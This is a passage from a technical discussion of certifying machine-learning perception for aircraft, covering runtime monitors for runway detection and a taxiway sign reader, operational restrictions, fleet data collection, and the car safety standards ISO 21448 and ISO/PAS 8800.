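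The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway, reported a false one or drew a box with too little overlap. The last column of the table follows from the published figures.

| Monitors in use | Errors rejected | Errors accepted | Correct results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
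| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

(The middle three columns are shares of all images.)

All three monitors together stop almost half the errors, but they also reject 41% of all images, most of which the detector got right, and the detector is still wrong on nearly 18% of the images they accept. The OOD monitor does hardly better than chance. It rejects 19% of images and stops errors on 4.1% of all images, while rejecting as many at random would have stopped errors on 3.9%. Adding it to the other two monitors doesn't make the detector any more reliable on the accepted images.

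One reason is that an unfamiliar image isn't necessarily difficult for the detector. If the OOD monitor cuts off 1% at each end of each of its four measurements, it should reject at most about 8% of images that resemble the training set. It rejected about 18% of the test images inside the landing cone, probably because none of the test runways were in the training set. The detector handled most of the rejected images correctly.

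Dario and colleagues also ran the OOD monitor on their artificially altered images. In the strongest fog, it rejected 95% of images. This effectively switches the detector off, which may be the right response to dense fog. The monitor did badly with a distortion that resembles looking through frosted glass. At medium strength, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of these images, and on 40.6% of those that the monitor accepted. Evidently the distortion changes the four measured properties too little for the monitor to detect it reliably.

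A monitor meant to catch unlisted conditions thus relies on a list as well, in this case four image properties. More elaborate monitors use learned features instead, but those come from training data too. In a system like the sign reader, the out-of-model-scope monitor also has nothing to examine when the network misses a sign, because it works on detections.

These results come from a small detector, a strict definition of error and deliberately simple monitors, so better results are possible. The ODD monitor is also worth having regardless of its effect on the error rate, because it enforces a limit that the certificate depends on. But Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability they achieved is too low for safety-critical use.

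Averaging over many images makes unfamiliar conditions easier to detect but takes time. Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, trained a network on simulated road scenes at dawn and added a second output that reconstructs the input image. The reconstruction tends to be worse for scenes unlike the training data. For single images, the results for dawn overlapped with those for other conditions such as night, fog and winter. Averaging over 50 images separated dawn from the other conditions completely, but took ten seconds at five images a second.

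That is fast enough for a change of season or nightfall. But an aircraft taxiing at 30 knots travels about 150 metres in ten seconds, and Pai's version of the sign warning has to recognise the sign from 85 metres. If only one sign is damaged, the aircraft will have passed it before the average changes. Sämann and Gross also found that the quality of the reconstruction didn't predict the network's accuracy on an image.

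Another kind of check works without recognising the condition. He and Schumann's monitor follows ASTM F3269, a standard for wrapping an untrusted component in conventional software that can switch to a safe fallback. The monitor can use signals from the navigation system and the aircraft as well as from the network. If the network's estimate of the aircraft's position disagrees with the navigation system's, the monitor can react whether the cause is glare, dirt or something nobody has thought of. For the sign reader, the map-based channel suggested earlier could expose missed signs in the same way.

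### Restricting use and learning from service

Developers can also narrow the permitted conditions. They could limit the sign reader to daylight, dry weather and three airports, and require a crew member to clean the lens before each flight and airport staff to inspect the signs every week. Restricting a listed condition often removes unlisted ones too. Banning the system in winter, for example, excludes snow piled against a sign, salt on the lens and frost on the lettering, even if nobody thought of them. Restricting the system to particular airports excludes every odd sign at other airports.

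However, the crew or the aircraft has to notice when conditions leave the permitted range. A ban on night use is easy to enforce with a clock and a position, but a ban on glare requires a way to detect glare, and the sun can appear from behind a building while the aircraft is already approaching the sign. Restrictions can also cover only those conditions that someone has identified. Each restriction makes the system less useful, and a sign reader that works only in clear daylight is unavailable when the crew would benefit from it most.

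Operating the system will eventually reveal conditions that the list left out. Carmakers already collect data this way on a large scale. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm, describes a loop in which a fleet flags wrong predictions or labels, people relabel those cases, and developers retrain the network and send it back to the fleet. According to the paper, Tesla's version had collected data from more than nine billion miles of supervised driving by early 2026.

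The system encounters new conditions before anyone has tested it in them. If a fleet uses the sign reader 1,000 times a day, a condition that occurs once in 100,000 uses will take about 100 days to appear, and the first evidence of it may be a missed warning. Developers can avoid this risk by first running the system so that it records its outputs but doesn't issue warnings.

They also need a way to notice the failures. If a fleet saves images only when the two networks disagree, it will never save an image of a sign that both missed. A better rule would be to save images whenever the map shows a sign nearby, whatever the networks report, along with a random sample of everything else.

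The developers must then use the records to update the list. The method of Christensen and colleagues can extend an ODD as new recordings arrive, but only along parameters that the aircraft already records. If nothing on board measures dirt on the lens, a person has to look at the images and add the parameter. The retrained network also needs new evidence. At a target of 10⁻⁵, that could mean another 300,000 tests, unless the developers can justify reusing some earlier results.

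### How the car standards treat unknown conditions

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is a car industry standard for systems that are dangerous even though nothing in them is broken. It covers hazards that arise because the specification has a gap or the technology isn't good enough. One example in its definitions is an uncommon road sign that the specification omits, so the car can't process it properly. Such a gap may be known or unknown (ISO, 2022). In the standard, a "triggering condition" is whatever turns one of these weaknesses into dangerous behaviour, such as the circumstances in which an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead.

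The standard divides scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers search for weaknesses and triggering conditions, then improve the system, restrict its use or hand control back to the driver. Switching a system on outside its ODD counts as misuse, even if the car could have prevented it. Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024 Review* describes the aim as gathering knowledge until the set of unknown unsafe scenarios is as small as possible.

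ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the system behaves safely in known scenarios and that the likelihood of meeting an unknown, unsafe one is "sufficiently low", in the words of *Automotive Industry Insights*, published by the industry association ASAM. They don't have to prove that their list of known scenarios is complete. They set a criterion for acceptable risk and derive a validation target from it, such as a given number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour.

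A test drawn at random from real operation is a sounder answer to the objection than a coverage score, because it doesn't need a list of conditions. If glare occurs in 1% of uses, it will occur in about 1% of the tests, whether or not anyone has named it. However, developers have to test a large number of real uses. Simulated tests can't replace these, since a simulator produces only the conditions that its makers included.

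ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends this approach to AI and adds a life cycle for datasets. Developers write requirements for a dataset, design and build it, verify it against the requirements, validate it for its intended use and maintain it during operation. At several of these stages they also analyse how the dataset could make the system unsafe. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), Abbaspour and colleagues describe the aim of this analysis as identifying "dataset insufficiencies" and proposing countermeasures. Their example is a dataset without night images for a car that will drive at night.

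The gap in that example is an easy one because the condition is already part of the intended domain. For other gaps, ISO/PAS 8800 relies on repeated analysis and field data, followed by retraining, revalidation and reapproval. ISO explains in the introduction that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements, so each project must argue for itself that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO has listed the document for revision since February 2026.

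ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that this hasn't been done for cars that drive themselves but can ask a human to take over. Without those rates, developers can't tell how rare an unknown condition must be before they can stop looking for it.

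According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 also requires monitoring after release, including a check of whether the estimate of remaining risk was accurate. This check can show that a list is incomplete before anyone knows what is missing. If developers claimed a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per use and the fleet recorded five failures in its first 100,000 uses, the claim would almost certainly be wrong, because a system that met it would have a 0.4% chance of failing at least five times.
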